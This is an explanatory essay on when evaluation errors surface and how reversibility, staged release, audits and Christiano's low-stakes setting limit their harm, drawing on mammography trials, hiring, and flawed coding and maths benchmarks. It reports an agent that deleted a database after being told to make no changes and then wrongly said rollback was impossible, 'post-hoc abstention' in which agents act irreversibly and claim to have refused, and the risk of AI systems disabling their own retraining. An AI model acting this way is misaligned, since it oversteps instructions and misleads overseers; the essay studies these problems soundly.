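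*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that people can undo exactly from actions they can only compensate for, such as booking a flight that the airline will cancel for a fee. After an action of the second kind, no procedure can avoid the loss involved in compensating for it. The only way to reduce that loss is to change the tools beforehand, by adding ways to undo or compensate for actions, or by moving irreversible steps later in the work.

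### Making a decision reversible in advance

A holding period delays the effect of a verdict so that someone can still cancel it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a buffer for AI agents that holds a change in memory, then commits it if the operation succeeds and passes an audit, or discards it otherwise. A company could hold outgoing emails in a similar way. However, a hold also delays every correct verdict. In the worked case, a hold that costs 10 and reveals the truth prevents an average loss of 50 if errors are permanent, but only 5 if reversal already limits the loss from each error to 50. A hold is useful only if something can reveal an error before it ends, such as a second check or a customer complaint.

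Backups let the decision take effect at once, but someone has to make them beforehand and check that they worked. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme treats an action as restorable only after the system has confirmed that it saved the earlier state. Of 59 recorded cases in which an agent added text to a file, only 15 met the conditions for relying on a private saved copy. In simulation, the saved copies restored the earlier state exactly in all 15 cases, and the scheme would have let these actions proceed without human approval. However, an action that can be undone can still be harmful for other reasons. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from runs in which the test's designers had planted malicious instructions, so skipping approval would also have removed a chance to notice an attack.

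Staged release starts with a small group and expands if nothing goes wrong. It is most useful when information comes only from use, so waiting provides none. Suppose the developer in the worked case first releases to 5% of users, and the delay and monitoring reduce the plan's value by 10. If the developer detects every bad release at that stage, each one loses 25 instead of 500. The plan is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 25 − 10 = 77.5, compared with 40 for approving everything now and 30 for waiting without learning. If half of all bad releases look fine in the small group and then do their full damage, the value falls to about 54, which is still better than full release.

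This calculation assumes that harm grows with the number of users. That is reasonable for a fault that inconveniences each user separately, but one malicious user may be enough to cause a disaster. Published weights are an even harder case, because a single early recipient can copy them to everyone else. A developer can get some of the benefit of staging by first offering the model through its own servers, where it can withdraw access. This stops further use but doesn't undo what people have already done with the model.

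### Can AI systems tell what they can undo?

These safeguards work only if someone knows which decisions need them, and companies increasingly leave that judgement to AI too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible action early in a task can also limit what can be corrected later, so a misjudgement at that point is especially harmful.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he had told it to make no changes. By Lemkin's public account, the agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The agent's claim was too pessimistic, but it could still have done harm, because a user who believed it might have rebuilt the database by hand or abandoned the project.

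One incident can't show how often such mistakes happen, and few experiments measure them directly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that well-known tests of AI agents don't score whether an agent kept a way to undo its actions. An irreversible payment or deletion counts as correct if it completes the task, even if the information behind it later proves out of date. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. It describes a failure it calls post-hoc abstention, in which an agent takes an irreversible action and then claims to have refused, so anyone who read only its final message would think it hadn't acted.

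Waghmare and Sufi's work suggests that reversibility is hard to classify. They compiled a register of 536 tools that AI agents can use and drafted the reversibility labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the register, while 67 were for harder to reverse and six were for easier. The sharpest difference was over exact restoration, which was the label for 31 of the sampled tools in the register but only two in the review. Neither set of labels is ground truth, so the comparison doesn't measure the AI's accuracy. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could restore it. But the AI also made plain mistakes, such as rating a browser search tool as read-only because it overlooked an option to write the results to a file.

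The makers of such tools often label them to show whether they only read data or might destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their five classes for 481 tools and found that 118 differed from the register. For 20 tools, the makers' labels would have let an action proceed where the register required human approval. An agent that trusts its tools' labels could therefore misjudge an action before it does any reasoning.

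Models may be capable of more caution than they normally show. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh and Ok (2026) had an agent predict the effect of each action that would change something, list specific ways the action could be wrong, and test each one without changing anything. The agent acted only if the tests ruled out every suspected error. On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, this raised the success rate over the best alternative by 14.9 percentage points when the model used its extended thinking mode and by 25.2 points when it didn't. The result suggests that looking for reasons against an action catches errors that are missed when looking for reasons in favour, but it concerns task success, so it doesn't establish that the agent could tell permanent effects from reversible ones.

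*Metis AI* (2026) argues more pessimistically, but without experiments, that systems that maximise expected utility are structurally biased towards irreversible action and commit too early. Fisher's model contradicts the general claim. Its landowner waits because she maximises expected benefit and her calculation includes the choice she will be able to make later. The bias appears only when a system leaves that later choice out, as Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts had done. A trained model may well make the same omission, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

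### Refusing and delaying can be irreversible too

The main objection to this caution is that inaction can also cause permanent losses. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has made this argument against the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a serious risk before anyone has proved it. If an AI reviewer holds back a security fix, attackers may steal data in the meantime, and that exposure can't be undone. If a screening system puts a good applicant on hold, she may take another job. According to the forum post on option value, delay often reduces benefits gradually and sometimes eliminates an opportunity altogether.

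*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of the drawbacks of refusal. Its system looks for a sequence of later steps that would undo an AI agent's proposed action and scores the action from 0 to 1. The weakest step sets the score, so one step without an undo reduces it to zero. In the main experiment, the system blocked every change that scored below 0.8. Across six models and simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, performance improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting.

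Four of the weaker models did better on airline bookings when blocked, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a reward scale from 0 to 1. But Qwen3.5-27B, which had the best unblocked score on airline bookings, did worse in all three settings, and the reward for gpt-oss-120B in the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A likely reason is that customers often want something done that can't be fully undone, so a capable agent loses more from being stopped than it gains from avoiding mistakes. Kang and colleagues caution that the reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm, so the blocked agents may have avoided some damage that wasn't scored.

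Option value has to be weighed against other benefits and losses, and acting now can still be the better choice. Fisher's model already includes the benefits that the owner gives up by not building today, and if they are large enough, she should build despite the option value. In the worked case, if the opportunity might disappear during the wait, waiting is worth 90 multiplied by the chance that the opportunity survives, minus 10. Waiting is still better than approving now unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above about 44%. If the opportunity is certain to survive but waiting exposes users to a 20% chance of a permanent loss of 300, the value of waiting falls from 80 to 20, and approving now is better.

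When both choices could do permanent harm, it often helps to look for a reversible version of either. An engineer can ship the security fix with a quick way to switch it off, or shut down the vulnerable feature for a day while someone reviews the fix. Until the chosen candidate has started work, an employer can keep a reserve list of the applicants its AI evaluator rejected, although the list helps only if someone goes back to it and the applicants are still available.

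## Why do some evaluation errors surface late or never?

Backups, holding periods and staged releases help only if someone learns of an error while there is still time to use them. Until then the error can go on doing harm, and the evaluator goes on making new ones. If an AI evaluator makes errors at a steady rate, the number that are undiscovered at any moment is

hidden errors = verdicts per day × error rate × discovery delay in days

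An evaluator that gives 10,000 verdicts a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes 100 errors a day. If each error is discovered after a day, about 100 are undiscovered at any time. If discovery takes 180 days, about 18,000 are undiscovered, even though the evaluator is just as accurate. To reduce that number to 100 through accuracy alone, the evaluator would have to cut its error rate from one in 100 to one in 18,000.

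The formula uses the average delay, which a few slow discoveries can dominate. If the evaluator makes 100 errors a day, and people find 90% of them within a day and the other 10% after 180 days, about 1,890 errors are hidden, and 1,800 of those are ones that take 180 days to find. If people never find that 10%, the number of hidden errors grows by ten a day for as long as the evaluator runs.

A long delay also makes the evaluator's record look better than it is. With a delay of 180 days, a new evaluator has no confirmed errors for its first six months, and an evaluator that suddenly gets worse keeps its good record for just as long.

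### Cancers that appear between screenings

Some errors stay hidden because the outcome takes time to appear. In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could take over part of that work, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the system marked suspicious spots for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. A woman whose score was too low could therefore have her mammogram read by one radiologist instead of two.

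False alarms come to light fairly soon, because a woman with a suspicious mammogram comes back for more tests. If the readers miss a cancer, nobody knows until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled screening. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, all the women had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025. The results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined.

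There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the result fell narrowly within that limit. Lund University's headline about fewer missed cancer cases goes further than these results support. It is safer to conclude that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44% without a large rise in missed cancers.

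Some interval cancers are not errors, because the tumour started or grew after the screening. Tabár, Faberberg and colleagues (1987), in *What is the optimum interval between mammographic screening examinations?*, followed women with clear mammograms in an earlier Swedish trial. Among women over 50, few interval cancers appeared in the first two years, but in the third year the rate rose to nearly half of that in the control group. Among women in their forties, the rate was nearly 40% of the control group's in the first year and nearly 70% in the second. Longer follow-up therefore reveals more of the errors, but it also counts more cancers that no reader could have seen, which makes the errors harder to distinguish.

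The MASAI researchers used an early proxy outcome to get a first sign that the system was safe without waiting five years. A proxy outcome is something that can be measured soon and should change with the outcome people care about. Their proxy was the number of cancers found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports interim results for the first 80,033 women, with 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. If the AI had been causing radiologists to miss many cancers, the detection rate would probably have been lower with AI support than without it, and the researchers would have known years earlier.

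The proxy is weaker as proof of benefit because it counts harmless tumours the same as deadly ones. Finding and treating harmless tumours is called overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, puts the full trial's detection rates at 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. It argues that the extra cancers suggest a benefit because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI support, most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after the follow-up ended, or never.

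The same doubt affects the trial's most favourable result. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. The researchers calculate it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. If AI support had prevented no interval cancers, the extra detections would still have produced about two thirds of the gain.

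### Applicants whom nobody hired

An evaluation error can stay hidden however long we wait if the verdict prevents the outcome that would have tested it. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty after the labels, or known outcomes, that exist for only some cases. In their example of bail decisions, people can see whether a released defendant returns to court, but not whether a defendant who was refused bail would have returned.

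Hiring works the same way. Suppose an AI evaluator screens 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 would do the job well, and the company hires the 100 it recommends:

| | Hired | Turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well | 60 | 140 |
| Would do badly | 40 | 760 |

The company can see only the first column. It knows that 60% of its hires work out, which may look respectable, but it doesn't know that the evaluator has turned down 70% of the good applicants. Its records would be the same if none of the 900 rejected applicants had been good.

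A stricter evaluator can even look better. If it recommends only its 20 favourites and 16 of them do well, its visible success rate rises to 80%, while the number of good applicants it turns down rises to 184. The same problem exists in training. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model's loss, calculated only from the people it accepted, keeps falling until the model reaches one end of its range. A designer who relied on that loss would choose an extreme model without good reason.

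In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. If the model would have refused a loan that a loan officer had granted, the repayment record showed which of them was right. If the model would have granted a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. D'Amour also points out that bad loans cost the lender money, while wrong refusals mostly hurt the applicant. The lender therefore has much more evidence and motive to correct bad loans than wrong refusals.

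A randomised trial can recover some of the missing information. Suppose a company randomly splits 2,000 applicants between recruiters who see an AI evaluator's advice and recruiters who don't. The recruiters with advice hire 60 people who do well, and those without it hire 50. Because the split was random, both groups of recruiters saw about the same number of good applicants, so those with advice turned down about ten fewer good applicants. The company can estimate this difference without knowing how many good applicants either group turned down.

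We can learn less from the trial about an AI evaluator that would decide alone. Suppose we compare an AI with human loan officers, and 10% of all applicants are people the officers refused but the AI would accept. If all of them would default, the AI is wrong about that 10%, and if all of them would repay, the officers are. With both kinds of error weighted equally, the difference between the two error rates could fall anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide. D'Amour explains that data from both halves of a randomised trial can narrow this range but can't reduce it to a single value.

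Another approach relies on some evaluators being more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and her colleagues call their version contraction. In hiring, a company would start with the applicants its most lenient recruiter accepted, because their outcomes are known. The AI evaluator then rejects the weakest of them, by its own ranking, until the share of all applicants rejected matches a stricter recruiter's. The company can then compare how many of the remaining hires failed with how many of the stricter recruiter's hires did. The comparison is fair only if both recruiters received similar applicants, and it doesn't cover people whom even the lenient recruiter rejected.

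*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm with judges in bail cases. Judges make these decisions millions of times a year, but outcomes exist only for the defendants they release. A judge may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, so a disagreement between the two doesn't always mean that either is wrong.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on differences between decision-makers, since one might accept a person whom another rejects. There would be fewer such differences to learn from if many employers bought the same AI evaluator. If it wrongly rejected an applicant at one company, it would probably reject them at the others too, and no employer would ever see that person's work.

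The most direct remedy is to accept a few of the rejected at random. In the example above, a random 100 of the 900 rejected applicants would include about 16 who did well, enough to show that the evaluator was missing many good people. If none of the 100 did well, the company could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 3% of the rejected applicants were good. But in the example, hiring the 100 would also mean hiring about 84 people who did badly. Interviewing them instead would be much cheaper, but the company would then be relying on an interviewer's opinion rather than their performance at work.

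A company can also choose its exceptions more carefully. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. They compared a conventional algorithm, which selects the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed, with one that also selects applicants to improve its predictions. If two applicants have the same predicted chance, the second algorithm selects the one whose prediction is less certain, then uses the result to update its predictions.

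The firm would have hired an estimated 27% of the applicants the exploring algorithm chose for interview, compared with 32% for the conventional algorithm and 10% for the human screeners. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of the exploring algorithm's choices, 4.2% of the conventional algorithm's and 9.4% of the firm's actual interviews. The conventional algorithm had a slightly higher success rate but would have learned little about groups on which the firm had little data.

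These numbers are estimates because selective labels affected the study too. The researchers had no outcomes for applicants the firm never interviewed, so they inferred them from similar applicants it did interview. The algorithms still did better than people in other checks, including a comparison of lenient and strict screeners. But the outcome was whether someone received and accepted an offer, which depends on the interviewers' judgement. The researchers had performance ratings for only a small subset of the people hired.

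An organization can check for false rejections by accepting a few rejected cases, if a false acceptance would do little harm or be easy to reverse. A lender, for example, can make a few small loans to applicants its model rejected. But an AI developer can't release a random few of the systems its safety assessor judged dangerous, so it needs another way to get evidence about false rejections.

### Graders with faults of their own

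People can see an outcome immediately and still miss the error, because they are using the faulty evaluator to judge that outcome. The best-documented cases come from benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that developers use to compare AI models. The graders in these cases are ordinary programs, rather than language models, that run tests on a model's code or check its answer against a stored one. Like language-model judges, they grade large numbers of answers automatically, and their mistakes went uncorrected for a long time.

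In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real faults in open-source software, and a fix passes if it satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 because an earlier version contained too many unfair tests. Three expert software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a new audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems).

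The audited problems were ones that models often failed, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 problems are still 16% of the 500, and they had survived three expert reviews and 18 months of heavy use. In about a third of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed.

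These faults lasted because a failed test looks the same whether the model or the test is wrong. While models were weak, people could blame every failure on the model. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI began to ask whether the models were at fault for the remaining failures. If the 82 flawed problems had been impossible to pass, the highest legitimate score would have been about 84%.

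OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type. The next day, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems from that benchmark, done with help from the AI model Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the feature the model being tested was supposed to build. One test would pass only an incorrect solution, because the benchmark had copied tests written before the software's developers fixed their mistake.

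OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the counts exclude any faults the filter missed. The forum post had made the problem public almost at once, so most of the five months was spent correcting the problem rather than discovering it. A commenter on the post wrote that he had audited the whole benchmark, reported the faults to its maintainers and received no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying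 solutions from the projects' histories.

Answer keys can be wrong even in mathematics, where answers are clearer than in software. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to a chronology on systems-analysis.ru, the first 300 problems were completed in February 2025 and 50 harder ones in June 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), together 42% of the original 350. Most of the problems had been complete for more than a year by then.

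Such errors can affect safety decisions as well as model rankings, because OpenAI uses coding benchmarks as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable than it is. If the capability is dangerous, the developer may conclude that the model needs fewer safeguards than it does. Tests that accept incomplete solutions make a model look more capable than it is, and are probably harder to discover because developers seldom complain about a pass. In the SWE-bench Pro review, the engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

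A company can look for faults like these by seeding, or mixing cases with known answers into the evaluator's ordinary work. Suppose it adds 100 seeded cases to each day's 10,000. An evaluator with a 1% error rate will get about one of them wrong. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, it will get about five wrong, a result the 1% rate would produce by chance on only about one day in 300. The company can then notice the decline within a day or two, when it might otherwise have stayed hidden for months. It still won't know which of the real verdicts were wrong, so someone has to check them.

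Something similar happened to OpenAI by accident when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed it knew about the setting from a later version of the software. The passes showed that the model had seen material related to the answers in training. OpenAI then found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions.

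That finding also shows a weakness of seeding. Once seeded cases are public, a model may recognise them and do better on them than on ordinary work. The seeds' answers also need checking, as FrontierMath's did. Seeds reveal only the kinds of error that people choose to include. If a fault affects one case in 10,000 and the seeds resemble ordinary cases, a company that adds 100 seeds a day will test for the fault about once every 100 days.

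OpenAI notes that flaws in its benchmarks have recently become easier to find because newer models can inspect tests and failed attempts in much more detail. Old errors may therefore surface once a stronger evaluator is available, if someone uses it to recheck earlier evaluations.

### When no answer ever arrives

Some evaluation errors never surface because no later event shows whether the verdict was correct. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on machine learning in medical selection, describes the "criterion problem", which is that people don't agree on what makes a good doctor. A medical school could admit every applicant, follow them all for 30 years and still not know which applicants it had judged correctly. Researchers often use supervisors' ratings instead, but these are verdicts too, and an AI evaluator that shares the supervisors' biases will appear accurate.

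Collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal a bias that all the data share. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that if two groups of patients have different recorded outcomes, observational data alone can't show whether the difference is real or comes from biased records. Finding out may take a dedicated experiment or a comparison with some other measure of health.

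How long an evaluation error lasts depends on whether anyone can devise a test that would expose it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. People judge some work by whether a number went up, and ordinary science and mathematics by experiments and proofs. They mostly have to judge what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, by thinking about it, and he considers the record of agreement and clear progress there much weaker. An AI evaluator that graded philosophical arguments could favour the same bad argument for decades without anything exposing the mistake.

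Sometimes the test that exposes an error arrives very late. Bowkis and colleagues recall that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to give it up. Physics has recovered from many such errors because its hypotheses are fairly easy to test. Such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with much confidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that parts of AI safety research are in an even worse position because they involve hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

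Until a test exists, people can make it possible to judge old cases again by storing what the evaluator saw, its verdict, its version and its instructions. Stored material has proved useful in breast screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) re-examined the mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden whose interval cancers had been diagnosed between 2013 and 2017. They ran an AI system on the images, and two experienced radiologists reviewed each case again.

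*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that the AI gave its highest risk score to 143 of the 429 mammograms from interval cancer cases. The radiologists judged that 96 of these 143 either showed minimal signs of cancer or were cases the original readers should have caught. The AI also marked the right place in 83 of the 143, so it might have helped prevent up to 19% of the interval cancers.

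Such a figure is optimistic because the radiologists knew that every woman in the set had developed cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see. The set contained no healthy women, so it couldn't show how many false alarms the same scores would cause. If the AI could recall only 4% of women for more tests, the estimated reduction fell to 11%, and at 1% it fell to under 5%. The MASAI trial found 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It isn't a direct test of these estimates because it used AI differently, to guide radiologists and share out their work.

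The mammograms could be checked against a later diagnosis. When no ground truth is available yet, a second verdict on an old case is only another opinion, and a newer evaluator trained on similar data may repeat the old mistake. A disagreement between the two still shows people which cases to check, but they have to work out for themselves which verdict was wrong.

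## When does later feedback make evaluation errors safe to tolerate?

Many evaluation errors are discovered later. If each one does little harm, letting the evaluator make mistakes and learn from them can be more efficient than reviewing every verdict in advance. Paul Christiano's low-stakes setting makes this idea precise by defining when an AI system that keeps retraining on its mistakes will, over a long period, do almost as well as one that had the right aims from the start.

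### The low-stakes setting

Christiano defined the setting in 2021 for AI systems in general, so it concerns decisions, not verdicts. Suppose a system makes T decisions one after another. The largest loss that one decision can cause is ρ (the Greek letter rho), and the latency k is the number of decisions the system makes before feedback on any one of them can change its behaviour. The target is a total loss, compared with an aligned system (one that tries to do what people want), of no more than

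O(ρk√T)

The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

The total grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks as the system makes more decisions. Ignoring the constant, if ρ is $10, k is 100 and T is 1,000,000, the total is 10 × 100 × 1,000, or $1 million, which is $1 per decision. If k is 1,000, the bound rises to $10 per decision, which is already the most that any decision can lose. The bound is therefore informative only when T is larger than k².

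Christiano includes all later consequences when he calculates ρ, and he assumes that an aligned system makes every later decision. A decision that let an AI system disable its own retraining would therefore have an enormous ρ, even if it caused no immediate harm. For the same reason, the setting requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from humans.

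The latency k is measured in decisions rather than days. Suppose a company's evaluator gives 10,000 verdicts a day, people learn of its errors after a week, and retraining takes three more days. Then k is 100,000, and at $10 per error the company could lose up to $1 million before the first correction takes effect. If the company doubles the number of daily verdicts without speeding up its feedback, k doubles.

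### The argument from online learning

In online learning, a branch of machine learning, a system makes decisions in sequence and learns from the result of each. Researchers measure its performance by regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight.

Christiano first splits the total loss into a part for each decision. He starts from a hypothetical case in which an aligned system makes all T decisions. The real system then replaces it for the first decision, then for the first two, and so on until the real system makes them all. Each replacement changes the outcome by at most ρ, and the changes add up to the whole difference between the two systems, so it is enough to compare them one decision at a time.

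The rest of the argument relies on gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. After each decision, training adjusts the system slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl, with no false bottoms), the regret after T decisions is at most

D²/(2s) + sG²T/2

where s is the size of each adjustment, D is the largest distance between two possible settings of the system and G is the steepest slope of the loss. If the adjustments are too small, the first term is large because the system takes a long time to reach a good setting. If they are too large, the second term is large because the system overreacts to each case. The best choice of s gives a total of DG√T, which is where the square root comes from.

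If later feedback corrects the evaluator's errors, nobody has to prepare it in advance for new kinds of case. When programmers start using an unfamiliar language, an AI code reviewer may judge their work badly until its developer retrains it on those code changes. The company can tolerate the errors made before then as long as each one does little harm.

### What a delay costs

Christiano gives his argument for k = 1, where feedback arrives before the next decision, and expects longer delays to work similarly. Since the early 2000s, researchers have proved bounds for convex losses that are better than his target. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) report in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* that the best achievable regret with a fixed delay grows with √(kT), and so with the square root of the delay.

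Weinberger and Ordentlich obtained this result in 2002 with a method that *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes and extends. The method runs k copies of the learner in rotation. Each copy handles every k-th case, so it has its feedback before its next turn. Each copy makes T/k decisions and has a regret of about √(T/k), so the total regret of the k copies is about √(kT).

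That bound holds even if someone chooses the cases to be as difficult as possible. Joulani and colleagues show that a delay only adds to the regret, instead of multiplying it, if the cases are independent draws from the same source. *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives a bound of the order of √T + k in this case. The table applies all three formulas to the earlier example, again ignoring constants.

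| Bound on total loss | Loss per decision, k = 100 | Loss per decision, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's target, ρk√T | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Hardest possible cases, ρ√(kT) | $0.10 | $0.32 |
| Independent cases, ρ(√T + k) | $0.011 | $0.02 |

A delay of 1,000 decisions, which made Christiano's bound useless, is therefore tolerable under the other two bounds. Spam filtering is closer to the second row, because senders change their messages to get past the filter. Breast screening is closer to the third, because tumours don't adapt to the radiologist.

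In practice, some feedback arrives much later than the rest. Suppose that, out of a million verdicts, 1,000 get feedback after 500,000 further verdicts and the others after 100. Under the formulas of Ryabchenko and colleagues, the delay adds about $245,000 to the bound on total loss if the learner waits for all the feedback, but only about $110,000 if it gives up on the 1,000 late cases. Giving up on them is reasonable because none of them can cost more than $10.

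The kind of feedback can matter more than the delay. A learner that receives the correct verdict can calculate which way to adjust. If it receives only the size of the loss, the bound that Ryabchenko and colleagues prove grows with T^(3/4) times the square root of the number of adjustable parameters. With a million decisions and 1,000 parameters, that is $10 per decision even without delay, and language models have billions of parameters. Real systems may do far better than the bound, but a corrected verdict is clearly more useful for retraining than an unexplained complaint.

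### Gaps in the argument

All of these results assume convex losses, but neural network losses are not convex. Training can settle on parameters that no small adjustment improves, even though much better ones exist. Theorists have not closed this gap, and *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (2026) still assumes convexity.

Christiano says he can't prove his bound for neural networks, but he expects something similar to hold. He argues that if training fails to find the best setting, it holds back an aligned system as much as a misaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This comparison makes sense for choosing between two AI systems. But an employer considering replacing a human recruiter needs to know whether the AI will become as good as the recruiter, and even the best model that training can find might be worse.

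The other gap is more serious for evaluation. The argument assumes that someone can calculate the true loss from each decision, but Christiano points out that the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns for years. He therefore settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one by our best estimates at the time, which means the feedback is also an evaluation that can be wrong.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, allow for this by adding a second term to the bound:

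O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ε′ is the fraction of cases the system still gets wrong after successful training. If ρ is $10 and ε′ is 1%, the second term is $0.10 per decision, however long the system runs. With k at 100, the first term falls to $0.10 after 100 million decisions. After that, most of the remaining loss comes from errors that further training of the same kind won't remove.

### Four conditions for tolerating errors

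The first condition is that the loss from each of the AI evaluator's errors must be limited; a low average loss is not enough. In an interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano imagined a system that works well in testing but decides to start killing people in one out of every quadrillion decisions. Its average performance would be excellent, but feedback on the fatal decision would come too late. A company can often set this limit itself, for example by capping the payments an AI may approve or releasing changes to a few users first.

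The later check must also be more accurate than the verdict. Suppose an evaluator's accept-or-reject verdicts are right 95% of the time, a later check is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 14% of cases, and the evaluator will be right in about two thirds of those, so a company that reversed the verdict after every disagreement would make its decisions worse. The check could still be useful for retraining, because random errors largely average out over many cases. Systematic errors don't, so an evaluator that learns from a biased check will acquire its bias.

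Corrections must also reach future verdicts, because reversing one bad decision leaves the evaluator unchanged. The evaluator must then make enough later verdicts for the corrections to help. A safety assessor that judges one new model a year gives ten verdicts in a decade. Even with immediate feedback after each one, Christiano's bound would allow an average loss of about a third of the worst case, and the worst case could be a catastrophe.

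Finally, the evaluator must not be able to influence the later feedback. A hiring system influences it by rejecting people, since nobody then sees how well they would have done the job. A human checker who sees the AI's verdict first may defer to it. The problem is worse when developers use verdicts as training rewards, because the evaluator then shapes the behaviour it will later judge.

### What random audits catch

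If feedback doesn't arrive by itself, an organisation can produce it by having people check a random sample of verdicts. If they check a share q of all verdicts and the evaluator makes m errors, the chance that at least one error is in the sample is

1 − (1 − q)^m

| Errors made | Chance of finding at least one, checking 1% | Checking 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
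| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% |

A small audit is therefore good at exposing recurring faults. An evaluator that gives 10,000 verdicts a day with a 1% error rate makes 300 errors in three days, and a 1% audit will very probably find at least one of them. But an error that happens only once has only a 1% chance of being in the sample. To have a 95% chance of catching it, people would have to check 95% of verdicts, and the organisation would save almost nothing by using the AI.

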